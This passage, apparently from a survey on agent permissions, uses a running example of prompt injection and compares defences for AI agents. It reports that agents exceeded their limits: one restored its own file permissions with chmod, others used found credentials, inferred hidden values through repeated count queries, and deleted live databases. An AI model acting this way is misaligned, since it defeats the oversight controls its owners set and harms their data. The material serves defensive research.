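| Kind of action | read, write, execute |
| Sensitivity of the action | low, moderate, high |
| Integrity of its result | trusted, unfiltered |
| Privacy of its result | general, personal |

While the agent works, SEAgent records which tools, databases and other agents have passed it information. SEAgent compares that record with the rules before each tool call. One rule stops the agent from sending email after a tool has returned personal, highly sensitive data. Another blocks moderately or highly sensitive changes after the agent has read unfiltered text from outside.

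If the administrator labels the tool that opens Maria's reports as personal and highly sensitive, the email rule blocks both the summary to Alice and the copy to Bob, while milder labels let both through. A rule can also check a call's arguments, for instance by requiring an address at a trusted domain, but that doesn't help here because Alice and Bob work for the same company. Only a rule about today's task could allow one email and block the other, and an administrator can't write that rule in advance.

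On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against one with SEAgent. This result depends on correct labels, which a language model proposed and people corrected. SEAgent also allows any call that no rule matches, whereas a fail-safe default would deny it.

Ji and colleagues measured how SEAgent affects ordinary work using API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use. With SEAgent, the share of correct calls fell from 79.27% to 71.34% on tasks with two tools, but rose slightly on tasks with one tool or at least three. In a second version of the test, the share on two-tool tasks fell from 74.39% to 50%. That version also switched on SEAgent's component for carrying information between turns, so the rules may not have caused the drop.

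The rules wrongly blocked only two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered", and then tried to record health data or register an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would allow both tasks, but anybody can edit Wikipedia, so the rules would also let through an instruction planted there.

### Permissions computed from the agent's plan

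In *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), the agent first lists the calls it plans to make. MiniScope then works out the narrowest OAuth scopes that cover those calls and asks the user to approve any that the agent doesn't already have. It keeps the user's real credentials away from the agent and checks each call against the approved scopes.

MiniScope compares scopes by using each service's documentation to list the API methods that each scope permits. If one scope's methods are a subset of another's, it places the first below the second in a hierarchy. Scope names are an unreliable guide to this order. For example, Outlook's `Mail.Read` permits methods that `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't, even though its name suggests that it's narrower.

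Many methods accept more than one scope, so choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately can give a poor total. Suppose a plan needs to search a staff directory and open one entry. One scope permits the search and three other methods. A second permits opening entries and three different methods. A third permits both calls and three others. The first two scopes together allow eight methods, but the third alone allows five. MiniScope finds the cheapest combination by solving an integer program, which in simplified form is:

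```
minimise     Σ cost(s) · x(s)        over all scopes s
subject to   Σ x(s) ≥ 1              for each planned call,
                                     over the scopes that permit it

x(s) = 1 if the agent gets scope s, otherwise 0
```

Each scope's weight is the number of methods it permits. This is easy to compute but crude, because a method that deletes mail counts the same as one that reads it. Adding the weights also counts a method twice if two chosen scopes permit it. Zhu and colleagues let developers substitute a different measure.

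MiniScope was tested on model-written requests for ten real services, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. For comparison, language models received the same plans and lists of scopes and chose from them. The proprietary models found the best set 70% to 83% of the time, and two open models did so 20% to 34% of the time. On tasks that spanned several services, GPT-5's choices allowed 1.12 times as many methods as MiniScope's, and Qwen 3's allowed 2.19 times as many. Newer models may do better, but MiniScope's solver gives an exact answer for its cost measure without using a model. MiniScope added only 1% to 6% to the running time.

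The solver also found six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude that requested more permissions than their advertised functions required. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for instance, offered only reading, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete messages. It requested access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough.

MiniScope computes scopes for whatever plan the agent makes. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, an email tells the agent to delete the message after replying. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope correctly includes the scope needed for it. The attack fails only if the user notices the request for wider access and refuses it. If the email instead says "also copy Bob" and the agent obeys, the user gets no extra prompt, because `gmail.send` covers both recipients.

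### Permissions derived from the user's words

Some systems derive the agent's permissions from Maria's request before the agent reads anything else, because instructions planted in what it reads later can change its plan but not what she typed.

Progent expresses these limits as rules that ordinary software can enforce. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) says Progent's rules cover tool names and arguments, so a rule could allow the email tool only when the recipient is Alice. During a task, Progent can narrow an agent's rules automatically but needs approval to widen them, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026).

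A person or a program still has to turn the request into rules. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model to do this. The dataset had 600 tasks at an invented company, each labelled with which of 15 permissions it needed. The model learned from 500 tasks and predicted permissions for the other 100.

Limiting each agent to its department's role removed 27.9% of the permissions it would otherwise have held, weighted by risk. Adding the small model's predictions raised this to 84.4%, but that figure includes permissions the model removed by mistake, and 21% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. For comparison, Noyan also tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which removed a needed permission in 11% of tasks but granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the small model. Before the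 experiments, Noyan had decided that a usable system must remove a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Neither model met both conditions at any setting.

PAuth derives the exact call that a service should expect. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, illustrate it with a user who asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit-card balance from a Chase bank account. No scope can state the amount, because nobody has looked up the balance yet. PAuth handles the payment like this:

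1. The user signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it, and both companies receive a copy.
2. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. It has no access to web pages or messages, so they can't mislead it. Ordinary software then extracts the one call that Chase should expect: a transfer to Citi of `Citi.getBalance(user) / 4`.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $400 with a signature that covers both the number and the query that produced it.
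4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $100 and attaches the signed balance. Chase checks the signature, divides 400 by 4 and makes the payment.

If the agent asks for $101 or names another recipient, Chase asks the user first. The agent's misbehavior can't change the expected call.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks and 634 calls that the tasks didn't justify, such as payments to the wrong account, and it stopped all 634. It let 71 of the 100 tasks through in their original wording without prompting the user. The other 29 left out a detail or referred to a file for it, as people's requests often do. All 100 went through only when the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell everything out.

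Every service must also run a language model and receive the text of the task. Translating a task cost $0.002 to $0.038 on average, depending on the model. Surapani and colleagues add that someone could manipulate the prompt so that PAuth derives more than the user intended.

PAuth would not let Maria's agent work unattended. A mail server can't predict the words of a summary that a language model will write, and PAuth marks such text as a value that nothing matches, so the server would ask Maria to approve the message. The agent could instead write the summary first and include it in the text that she signs. Either way, she would have to read the summary before it went out. PAuth works much better for a payment that a server can calculate.

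A user may also add a second task partway through, when the agent may already have read hostile text. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, clearing the agent's context and predicting its permissions again is secure, but the agent loses what it has learned.

### Maria's request with AC4A

Maria's remaining option is to grant permissions as the agent needs them. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches each permission to a resource rather than to a tool, so the same permission applies whether the agent reaches a calendar through its API or its website.

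Each application supplies a tree of its resources, a list of actions, a function that works out which permissions a call requires, and a function that subtracts a granted permission from a required one. Suppose the file server, the HR system and the mail service have each supplied these. The staff and mail trees below are invented for this example. A question mark stands for any value.

The agent starts with no permissions. When it tries to open the reports, AC4A refuses and shows Maria what is missing:

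```
read   Directory(srv)::Directory(reports)::File(?)
```

She grants it, and the agent reads the files. It then tries to look up Alice's address, which requires `read Person(Alice)::Email`. Maria grants that too, and the HR system returns alice@example.com. Only now can the agent name the recipient, so the mail permission comes last. The final list is:

```
read   Directory(srv)::Directory(reports)::File(?)
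read   Person(Alice)::Email
send   Recipient(alice@example.com)
```

If the agent obeys the planted line and adds Bob, AC4A subtracts what Maria has granted from what the call requires:

```
required:   { Recipient(alice@example.com), Recipient(bob@example.com) }
granted:    { Recipient(alice@example.com) }
remaining:  { Recipient(bob@example.com) }
```

Something remains, so AC4A refuses the call. However, the list doesn't limit what the message says, and AC4A keeps a permission until somebody removes it, so the agent could write to Alice again on Friday about something else. Sharma and Grossman give a similar example, in which a user lets an agent change one calendar event and the agent later uses the same permission to delete another event on that date.

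AC4A's protection depends on applications supplying correct functions. If a calendar's function lists only January for a call that also reads half of February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit. Before an agent sees a web page, AC4A covers the parts that the agent isn't allowed to use. Someone has to identify those parts in a configuration file, and anything not listed there stays visible. The file can become out of date when the website is redesigned.

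Sharma and Grossman demonstrated AC4A with a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook's calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. They deliberately made requests that AC4A should block, and it blocked them. They reported no success rates and didn't test whether users choose sensible permissions.

AC4A has four settings for what happens after an agent is refused access to a resource. The agent can ask the user or look for a way to do without the resource. A model can also propose the missing permission, which takes effect either once the user confirms it or immediately. Sharma and Grossman call the last setting "YOLO" and say it provides no security beyond keeping a log.

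### Approvals that people stop reading

Maria answered three prompts to send one email. To estimate the burden over a longer period, Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of requests to a Gmail agent. Between 18% and 60% of the requests needed a confirmation, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. One of these users, played by a language model, confirmed a quarter as often with MiniScope as with a system that asked about every API method separately. Simulated users don't get tired, though, so the experiment can't show how carefully people would read the prompts.

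Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the users weren't necessarily careless. But a user who sees a long run of reasonable requests has little reason to study the next one. Wei and Xiong therefore regard prompt fatigue as a security vulnerability. They want each prompt to show the consequence of approving it and any less intrusive alternative.

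Designers can reduce the number of prompts by making each approval cover more. MiniScope deliberately prompts the user to approve whole scopes, so it can't stop the copy to Bob. AC4A can stop it, but it has to prompt the user for every new recipient.

Some coding agents now let a model approve actions in the user's place. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested this feature in three widely used products. When the checkers had only the user's original request, they wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond it. They did better with explicit rules about what the user had authorised, though someone has to write those rules. The improvement suggests that models apply stated limits more reliably than they infer limits from a request.

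Models also make mistakes when they write permissions. *Trust Is Not a Score* summarises a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task required and granted unused or sensitive ones. Making such a model stricter doesn't solve the problem, because it then removes more of the permissions that tasks need. Both models in Noyan's experiment also made both kinds of error. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should measure wrongful refusals and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

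### An exact fit to the wrong plan

A list of exactly the permissions a plan needs can still permit too much if the agent picks a plan that needs more than another would, which can also happen under a role. If Maria's agent decides to upload the reports to an outside analysis service instead of summarising them locally, MiniScope will compute exactly the scopes the upload needs. Wei and Xiong call such a result "*exact* and still excessive", and Zhou and Zhang make the same point about any optimiser that starts from a needlessly intrusive plan.

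Finding the least privilege for a task is a different problem from finding it for one plan:

```
for a plan p:    find the cheapest permissions that cover p
for a task:      find the cheapest permissions that cover
                 any plan that would do the task well enough
```

The least privilege for a task is much harder to work out. Someone has to judge which plans would do the task well enough, and the outside service might write a better summary than the local plan would. They also have to compare the permissions each plan needs. That is easy here because the upload plan needs all the local plan's permissions plus one more. It is harder if one plan reads a payroll file locally and the other sends harmless figures to an outside service, since neither set of permissions contains the other.

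Wei and Xiong propose that the agent first look for a plan that fits the permissions it already has. If it still requests the outside service, the system should show Maria that this needs an extra permission and tell her what would be disclosed. They specify this design but haven't measured how well it performs.

Agents often don't choose a less powerful tool unprompted, even when it would be enough. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test with 544 scenarios of this kind, in which six of the 11 models chose a more powerful tool in over 30% of cases.

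Withholding a permission can lead an agent to a better plan. *Aletheia* (2026) uses this idea to check the rules files that contain instructions for coding agents on a project. It removes a permission requested in a rule, runs the task again and checks whether the result still passes the project's tests. If it does, the task didn't need the permission, even if the agent's first plan did. This method requires a task that can be repeated safely and tests that cover everything the user wanted. Software projects often meet both conditions, but a task that sends real emails can't be repeated safely.

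Parkinson and colleagues would instead show the agent a price for each permission. In their example, reading costs 1, writing 3 and administering 9, and the agent pays from a limited budget for as long as it holds the permission. The price rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send information out or change something. An agent that has had one of these three pays 1.5 times the basic price, and one that has had two pays 3 times the basic price and can't buy the third. Giving up a permission doesn't help, because the agent may still remember what it read.

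The proposal is untested, and Maria's task shows how it could go wrong. Her reports are sensitive and may contain planted text, and the agent has to email Alice a summary of them. If the company labelled the reports both sensitive and untrusted, the agent could read them but could never send the summary.

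## Why is the check at the resource the last line of defence, and what gets past it?

However well someone chooses a task's permissions, they limit Maria's agent only if something refuses the calls they leave out. Four layers could stop the copy to Bob:

| Layer | What it does | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Model training | makes the model less likely to obey planted text | wording the training didn't prepare it for |
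| Prompt rules | tell the model what it may do in this job | rules the model misreads or ignores |
| Tool gateway | checks each call on its way to a service | calls that take another route |
| Resource check | checks the request where the file, record or mailbox is | anything the credential permits |

Training and prompt rules influence the model's choices. A tool gateway, a checkpoint between the agent and the services it calls, can refuse a call whatever the model chose, and so can the check at the resource, which the service itself runs. The resource check comes last because the service acts once the call passes it. A mail service, for example, sends a message as soon as it accepts the request.

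The case for relying on the resource check has four premises:

1. Nobody can rely on the agent to choose only acceptable actions.
2. Every path to the resource goes through its check.
3. The agent can't change anything the check reads, such as the ACL or the identity on the request.
4. The agent's credentials permit less than the harm people fear.

If all four premises hold, the harm has a limit that doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Premise 1 is the reason for wanting such a limit, and the other three provide it, though each of them fails in some real systems.

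### How reliably models refuse

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attackers can improve their odds by searching for wording that works.

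Telling models who is authorised makes them refuse more unauthorised requests, but some still get through. *SudoBench* (2026) tests models on pairs of requests, one authorised and one not. Without information about authorisation, the two requests look identical, and models refused 40% of the unauthorised ones. With that information they refused 86%, but they completed just 61% to 63% of the authorised requests in every condition. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of the unauthorised requests but completed 33% to 61% of the authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of the authorised requests but refused 32% of the unauthorised ones.

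Models also differ widely in how well they keep their own database queries within a role's limits. In a small test of limits on which rows a role can access, *Benchmarking Text-to-SQL under Role-Based Access Control* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke the limits 2.8% of the time and DeepSeek-Coder 50.3%. Newer models may do better, but a row policy in PostgreSQL hides the same rows from an agent's account whatever query the model writes.

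### Paths that avoid the check

Premise 2 is false when a server has no check. Two in five of the working remote MCP servers that Zhou and colleagues found offered their tools without authentication. If Maria's mail tool server were one of them, anyone who could reach it could send mail as Maria. Gmail would still check the server's token, but would accept it because it is valid.

The check also fails when an account is exempt from it. Root skips nearly all file permission checks, and the `service_role` account in the Supabase demonstration skipped row-level security. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that their model has the same weakness, since "one uninstrumented service is one hole".

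### Rules that the agent can change

Premise 3 fails when an agent owns a file that it isn't supposed to read. Suppose the agent's account created draft.txt, and an administrator later removes all the file's permissions. The agent can simply restore them:

```
$ cat draft.txt
cat: draft.txt: Permission denied
$ chmod u+r draft.txt
$ cat draft.txt
Revenue rose by 4% in the third quarter ...
```

A file's owner may change its permissions, so the kernel is applying its rules correctly when it lets an agent running as the owner do so. To keep the agent out, the administrator has to give the file to another account or move it to a folder that the agent can't search.

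Coding agents' permission settings are often stored in a file too. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. The agents can edit files in the user's project folders without asking, but they need approval to write anywhere else in the user's home folder, because a change to the agent's configuration or the shell's startup file could alter the agent's permissions.

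An agent can also change the identity on its requests by using another credential it finds. If a script in the project folder contains an administrator's password and the agent logs in with it, the database will check the administrator's permissions instead of the agent's.

### Credentials that already permit the harm

Whether premise 4 holds depends on which harm the credential is meant to prevent. The scope `gmail.send` is narrow enough to protect Maria's inbox but not to keep the company's reports from a competitor. Someone therefore has to name the harm before deciding whether a credential is narrow enough.

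### Planted text can choose but not add

Wei and Xiong prove a version of the argument for prompt injection. Let C be the set of effects that Maria's grant allows, and let κ(c) be the effects that a service declares a call c can have. A checkpoint permits the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C. The theorem says that, whatever text the agent reads, every effect the checkpoint permits is in C. The proof is short:

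1. Planted text can reach the checkpoint only by changing the call that the agent makes.
2. The checkpoint tests the changed call, including its arguments, against the same C.
3. The text can't replace C, because the checkpoint accepts only signed grants. A sentence in a report that says "Maria has approved this" has no valid signature.
4. So any call that passes has only effects that were already in C.

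The text can still influence which of the permitted effects happen. How much this matters for the line "also copy Bob" depends on the grant:

| The grant allows | What happens if the agent obeys |
|---|---|
| sending the summary to Alice | the checkpoint refuses the copy to Bob |
| sending the summary to Alice or Bob | Bob receives it |
| sending any mail, as `gmail.send` does | Bob receives it, and so could a stranger |

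Even the narrowest of these grants leaves some choices open. Planted text could make the agent send Alice the summary three times, or stop before sending it. The theorem also assumes that the service's declaration takes the recipient into account. If the service declares only that the call "sends mail", the checkpoint can't distinguish mail to Alice from mail to Bob and has to refuse both under the narrow grant.

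As with the theorem on delegation, the limit covers what actually happens only if every effect passes a checkpoint and every declaration is true. Wei and Xiong don't show how to guarantee that declarations are true for services run by other companies.

### What a gateway adds to prompt rules

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues tested how much a gateway improves on instructions. They gave agents 71 tasks on simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two systems that companies use to track work and support requests. Some agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 or GPT-5 mini, and others on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 or Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each task three times with each of 17 combinations of model and protection, for a total of 3,621 trials.

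One group of agents received only a short description of their role and tools. A second group also received six rules about handling data. A third group had the same rules and a gateway that checked each call and edited the response before the model received it. The gateway could refuse a call, narrow a search, drop records, remove fields or mask sensitive text.

A trial counted as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change took effect in the simulated service. Ordinary software checked each trial's records for these failures, and a language model judged whether the agent had completed the task.

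| Outcome | No rules | Prompt rules | Prompt rules and gateway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any failure | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0% |
| Exact protected value in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change in the service | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Task fulfilled | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done safely | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The rules led the agents to disclose less in their answers but hardly changed what they read or did. In a separate test with Claude Sonnet 4.6, a second model reviewed the agent's messages in place of a gateway. Failures still occurred in 58.6% of those trials, because the reviewer received each message only after the tools had returned data and made changes.

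Some scenarios had many more tasks than others, so Millstone and colleagues also estimated the effect with each scenario weighted equally. On that estimate, adding the gateway to the rules cut failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 27.7 to 54.9. A fault in the simulated services affected 116 trials in the main comparison, and excluding them lowers the estimate only slightly, to 40.5 points.

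The share of tasks fulfilled fell from 79.1% to 60.9% for two reasons. Twelve of the 71 tasks required something the gateway was supposed to refuse or hold for approval, so no agent could fulfil them. Agents also fulfilled only 71.7% of the 54 tasks in which the gateway allowed the call but edited the request or response. Only five tasks needed no intervention, too few to show how often a gateway would obstruct ordinary work.

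Millstone's team works at Redpanda, which has a production version of this gateway and therefore a commercial interest in the result. The team has released its code and transcripts for others to check. The experiment tested a gateway, not the native checks of Jira or ServiceNow. The simulated services carried out every forbidden change that reached them, as a real service would if the agent's credential were too broad. The results therefore don't show how well a narrow credential would have worked without a gateway.

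One part of the experiment suggests that a check on whole records can miss sensitive content inside them. Many of the failures came from content the agent shouldn't have seen in records it was allowed to open. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a gateway that could only refuse calls, narrow searches and drop records avoided failure in 46.7% of trials. Removing sensitive fields from the permitted records raised this to 69.4%. Masking whole values and blocking writes to certain fields raised it to 88.6%, and masking passwords and similar patterns within text raised it to 100% on these tasks.

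### Why a gateway and a resource check need each other

Suppose an agent is meant to summarise issues from one engineering project, but its credential can read many. The service will accept a request for any of them. A gateway rule can limit this agent to the one project, even if the service offers no credential that narrow.

However, a gateway can check only the calls that go through it. If the agent can also run shell commands and finds an API key in a settings file, it can contact the service directly, and then only the service's own check remains. For calls that do go through the gateway, both limits apply:

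`permitted = what the gateway allows ∩ what the credential allows`

Millstone and colleagues keep the service's credential behind the gateway so that the agent never holds it. The agent then can't call the service directly unless it gets another credential. The gateway also relies on the platform to identify each agent correctly. If an agent could leave out its identity, the gateway would apply the data owner's general limits instead of the narrower ones for that agent.

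A gateway also needs a description of the data a tool returns before it can reliably remove a field such as salary. A study that the Redpanda team cites found that only 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source MCP servers came with a formal description of that data. For the rest, somebody has to write one and keep it up to date.

Some gateways hide the tools an agent isn't authorised to use. In *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026), models that could see such tools chose one in 48.5% to 68.5% of 200 tasks. When a gateway removed those tools from the list, the rate fell to zero because the models had nothing unauthorised to choose. But the server may still run a hidden tool for an agent that knows or guesses its name, so the gateway has to check the call as well.

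### Two permitted calls that leak data

Even when all four premises hold for each request, the agent can still cause harm through a combination of requests. *ToolGuardian* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads a record from a database and then updates a project on GitHub. Each tool passes a security review on its own, because the database tool can't send anything outside the company and the GitHub tool can't read the company's records, but an agent that uses both can publish a customer's record.

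Simon Willison, who writes about AI software, calls the combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate externally the "lethal trifecta". Maria's agent also has all three when it reads the reports and sends mail, and neither service's check covers both steps. Removing any one of the three stops this kind of attack, but Maria's task may need them all.

A similar leak can happen on a phone, where the operating system normally prevents one app from reading another's data. An agent that uses the phone as a person would can read a private message on the screen and type it into a malicious app. *Who Asked for My Data?* (2026) points out that the barriers between apps and the permission checks remain in place, but they don't stop the agent from copying what it can see from one app to another. Most of the 11 real attacks on agents that Christodorescu and colleagues examined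 involved information flowing somewhere it shouldn't have.

### Working out a value from counts

An agent can also learn a value that no single query returns. Suppose a database will say how many payments are above a given amount, but the agent isn't supposed to learn the largest payment. If that payment is 1,910 and the agent knows it is a whole number below 2,048, it can halve the range with each question:

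```
Any payments of 1024 or more?   yes   →  1024 to 2047
Any payments of 1536 or more?   yes   →  1536 to 2047
Any payments of 1792 or more?   yes   →  1792 to 2047
Any payments of 1920 or more?   no    →  1792 to 1919
```

Eleven questions are enough to find the exact amount, since 2¹¹ = 2,048. In *FactGate*, Wu (2026) tested whether agents would do this. Agents running on two Claude models had to find a department's largest payment as precisely as possible, under a rule that allowed them only to count rows. PostgreSQL's row-level security limited them to the department's rows. In all nine runs, the agents followed the rule but still found the value it was meant to hide, usually to within less than one unit, after 19 or 20 counts.

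FactGate adds a budget that covers all the queries in a task. Each new condition that the agent tests and each new result counts against the budget, which was 12 in this experiment, so a new threshold usually used two. The agents made an opening count and tested five thresholds before FactGate refused the next one. In seven of nine runs, the remaining range was 625 units wide, and in the other two it was wider.

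The budget had little effect on a legitimate task in the same experiment. Agents had to list the payments of at least 1,000 and succeeded in all nine runs. FactGate refused their first attempt to list every payment, so they asked for only the ones they needed.

But the original budget blocked one query in a longer series of 23 legitimate ones. Doubling the budget allowed all 23, but also allowed queries at enough different thresholds to find the secret value. None of the eight budget sizes that Wu simulated allowed every legitimate query while protecting the value. The pilot was small, with 36 agent runs on a ten-row table. Each new task also gets a new budget, so somebody has to notice if an agent keeps starting new tasks and querying the same payment.

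An HR operation that returns only average salaries can leak an individual salary in the same way. If five people earn 60,000 on average, and the four besides Bob average 55,000, then Bob earns 5 × 60,000 − 4 × 55,000 = 80,000. To prevent this, the HR system has to restrict which groups an agent can ask about as well as what the operation returns.

The gateway in the Redpanda experiment had the same weakness. It hid customers' email addresses, but one agent could still search by address and see how many records matched. The agent found two matches for "@partner", then one each for "yara" and "singh". In four other trials, agents worked out a hidden address from a person's name and the company's usual email format. The gateway had kept the address from the model each time, so blocking more fields wouldn't necessarily have helped.

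### Deletions that the permissions allowed

An agent can also destroy something it has permission to delete, without any attacker or leak. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and wiped it, and backups restored only part of the data, according to the Russian news report *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026). Another agent wiped the finished edit of a television season from a production server, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers an allegation that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

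A narrower credential can prevent some of these accidents. If the agent's password works only for the test database, the agent can't use it to damage another database by mistake. But an agent whose job is to clear out old files needs permission to delete files, and the file server can't stop it from deleting one it has wrongly judged to be old.

Wei and Xiong suggest basing the permission an agent needs for an action on how easily someone can reverse it. An agent could have standing permission to read, and to make changes that someone can undo with some effort. Payments, disclosures and physical actions would need fresh approval from a person, because nobody can reliably reverse them. A deletion would count as reversible only if a usable copy exists elsewhere.

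### Tracking where information goes

Information-flow control addresses leaks with labels that travel with the data, as in provenance tracking. Besides showing whether the data came from a trusted source, a label can say who may read it. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, explain how labels combine. Anything the agent derives from two documents may go only to people who may read both:

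```
readers(q3.txt)       =  { Maria, Alice, Bob }
readers(margins.txt)  =  { Maria, Alice }
readers(summary)      =  { Maria, Alice }
```

Before the agent sends something, the system applies two rules, and the message needs to satisfy only one of them:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted influenced the decision to send.
- **Permitted flow:** every recipient may read the data.

Suppose the agent has read a report that the company labels untrusted. The trusted-action rule now fails, but the agent can still send the summary to Alice because she may read both files. The system refuses to send Bob a copy, or asks Maria about it. Parkinson and colleagues' pricing scheme would have blocked the message to Alice too, because it ignores recipients' permissions. If Bob could read both files, the system would let the agent send him the copy. Maria might not want that, but Bob wouldn't learn anything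 he couldn't already read.

Once an agent reads untrusted text, everything it does can quickly become untrusted. One solution is to keep the text away from the model that plans the task. If the task is to summarise a report and send the summary to Alice, the planning model receives only a placeholder such as `[report_1]`. A second model, which has no tools, reads the report and writes the summary, and the planning model sends it to Alice without reading it. A line planted in the report could distort the summary but couldn't change the recipient.

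This doesn't work if the plan depends on what the text says. If a user asks an agent to carry out ten items listed in an email, the planning model has to read the email, and every later action could then need approval. Kolluri and colleagues let the user mark the email as trusted, which replaces ten questions with one, but the user then has to notice any planted instruction in the email.

Earlier systems of this kind completed up to 30% fewer tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark than agents without the restrictions. In Kolluri's system, the agent can see the labels and rules, so it can plan around them. The system completed up to 9% more tasks without human help than FIDES, an earlier system it builds on, and cut the number of approvals needed by up to about half.

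Labelling is harder in a browser, because one web page can combine a shop's own text, customers' reviews and the user's saved card number. Browsers already restrict what code from one site can do with data from another, but an agent can still leak private data within a single site, for instance by posting account details in a public comment. Many legitimate tasks also require copying information between sites. In *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026), each trusted site labels the parts of its pages. The system hides untrusted and confidential parts until the agent needs them, and asks the user before any action that would break the rules.

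The researchers tested SPIDES with five models on 28 artificial websites. To make the test as hard as possible, they let the attacker decide what the model did whenever it had read untrusted text. SPIDES blocked all 56 attacks, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against a defence that only controlled flows between sites. Agents with SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the harmless tasks. However, the artificial sites had complete and correct labels, which real websites would have to add.

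*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes a common problem called label explosion. As data from many sources mixes, everything can end up with every label, so the labels can no longer be used to tell safe actions from unsafe ones. Tracking also slows agents down, according to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026). It does little to prevent mistaken deletions, since an agent can delete the wrong folder without sending data anywhere or reading anything untrusted.

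### Approvals, backups and logs

Asking a person to approve an action can catch a bad combination of calls or a mistaken deletion before it takes effect, provided the prompt includes the details they need to spot the mistake. "Delete database?" doesn't help someone who thinks the agent is using the test copy. The prompt has to name the database and show that it is live.

The approval also has to apply to the exact call the person saw. In the Redpanda team's design, the gateway stores the call, and the agent can't change it or reach the approval channel. If nobody answers by the deadline, the gateway refuses the call. The released version can hold a call but can't carry it out after approval, so the team's experiment didn't test this part. The team also recommends reviewing the rules when approval requests increase, because of prompt fatigue.

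PegasusAI Studio lets agents read logs and documentation without asking, to save people's attention for risky actions. Submitting a workflow always requires approval, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

Backups help only after something has gone wrong, but they work whether the cause was an attack, a mistake or a careless approval. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete or overwrite the backups, or one mistake could destroy both the data and its backups. Somebody also has to test that the backups restore everything, as the partly recovered database in July showed.

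Logs can reveal patterns that no single check detects, such as twenty counts that together narrow down one person's salary. Finding these patterns requires combining records from several systems, which is much easier if each entry names both the agent and the user. The agent must not be able to edit the log. Logs can also create privacy problems, because a record of everything Maria's agent does is largely a record of Maria's work. Millstone and colleagues recommend that the company tell workers what it records, limit who can read the records and how long it keeps them, and not use them in decisions about workers' employment.
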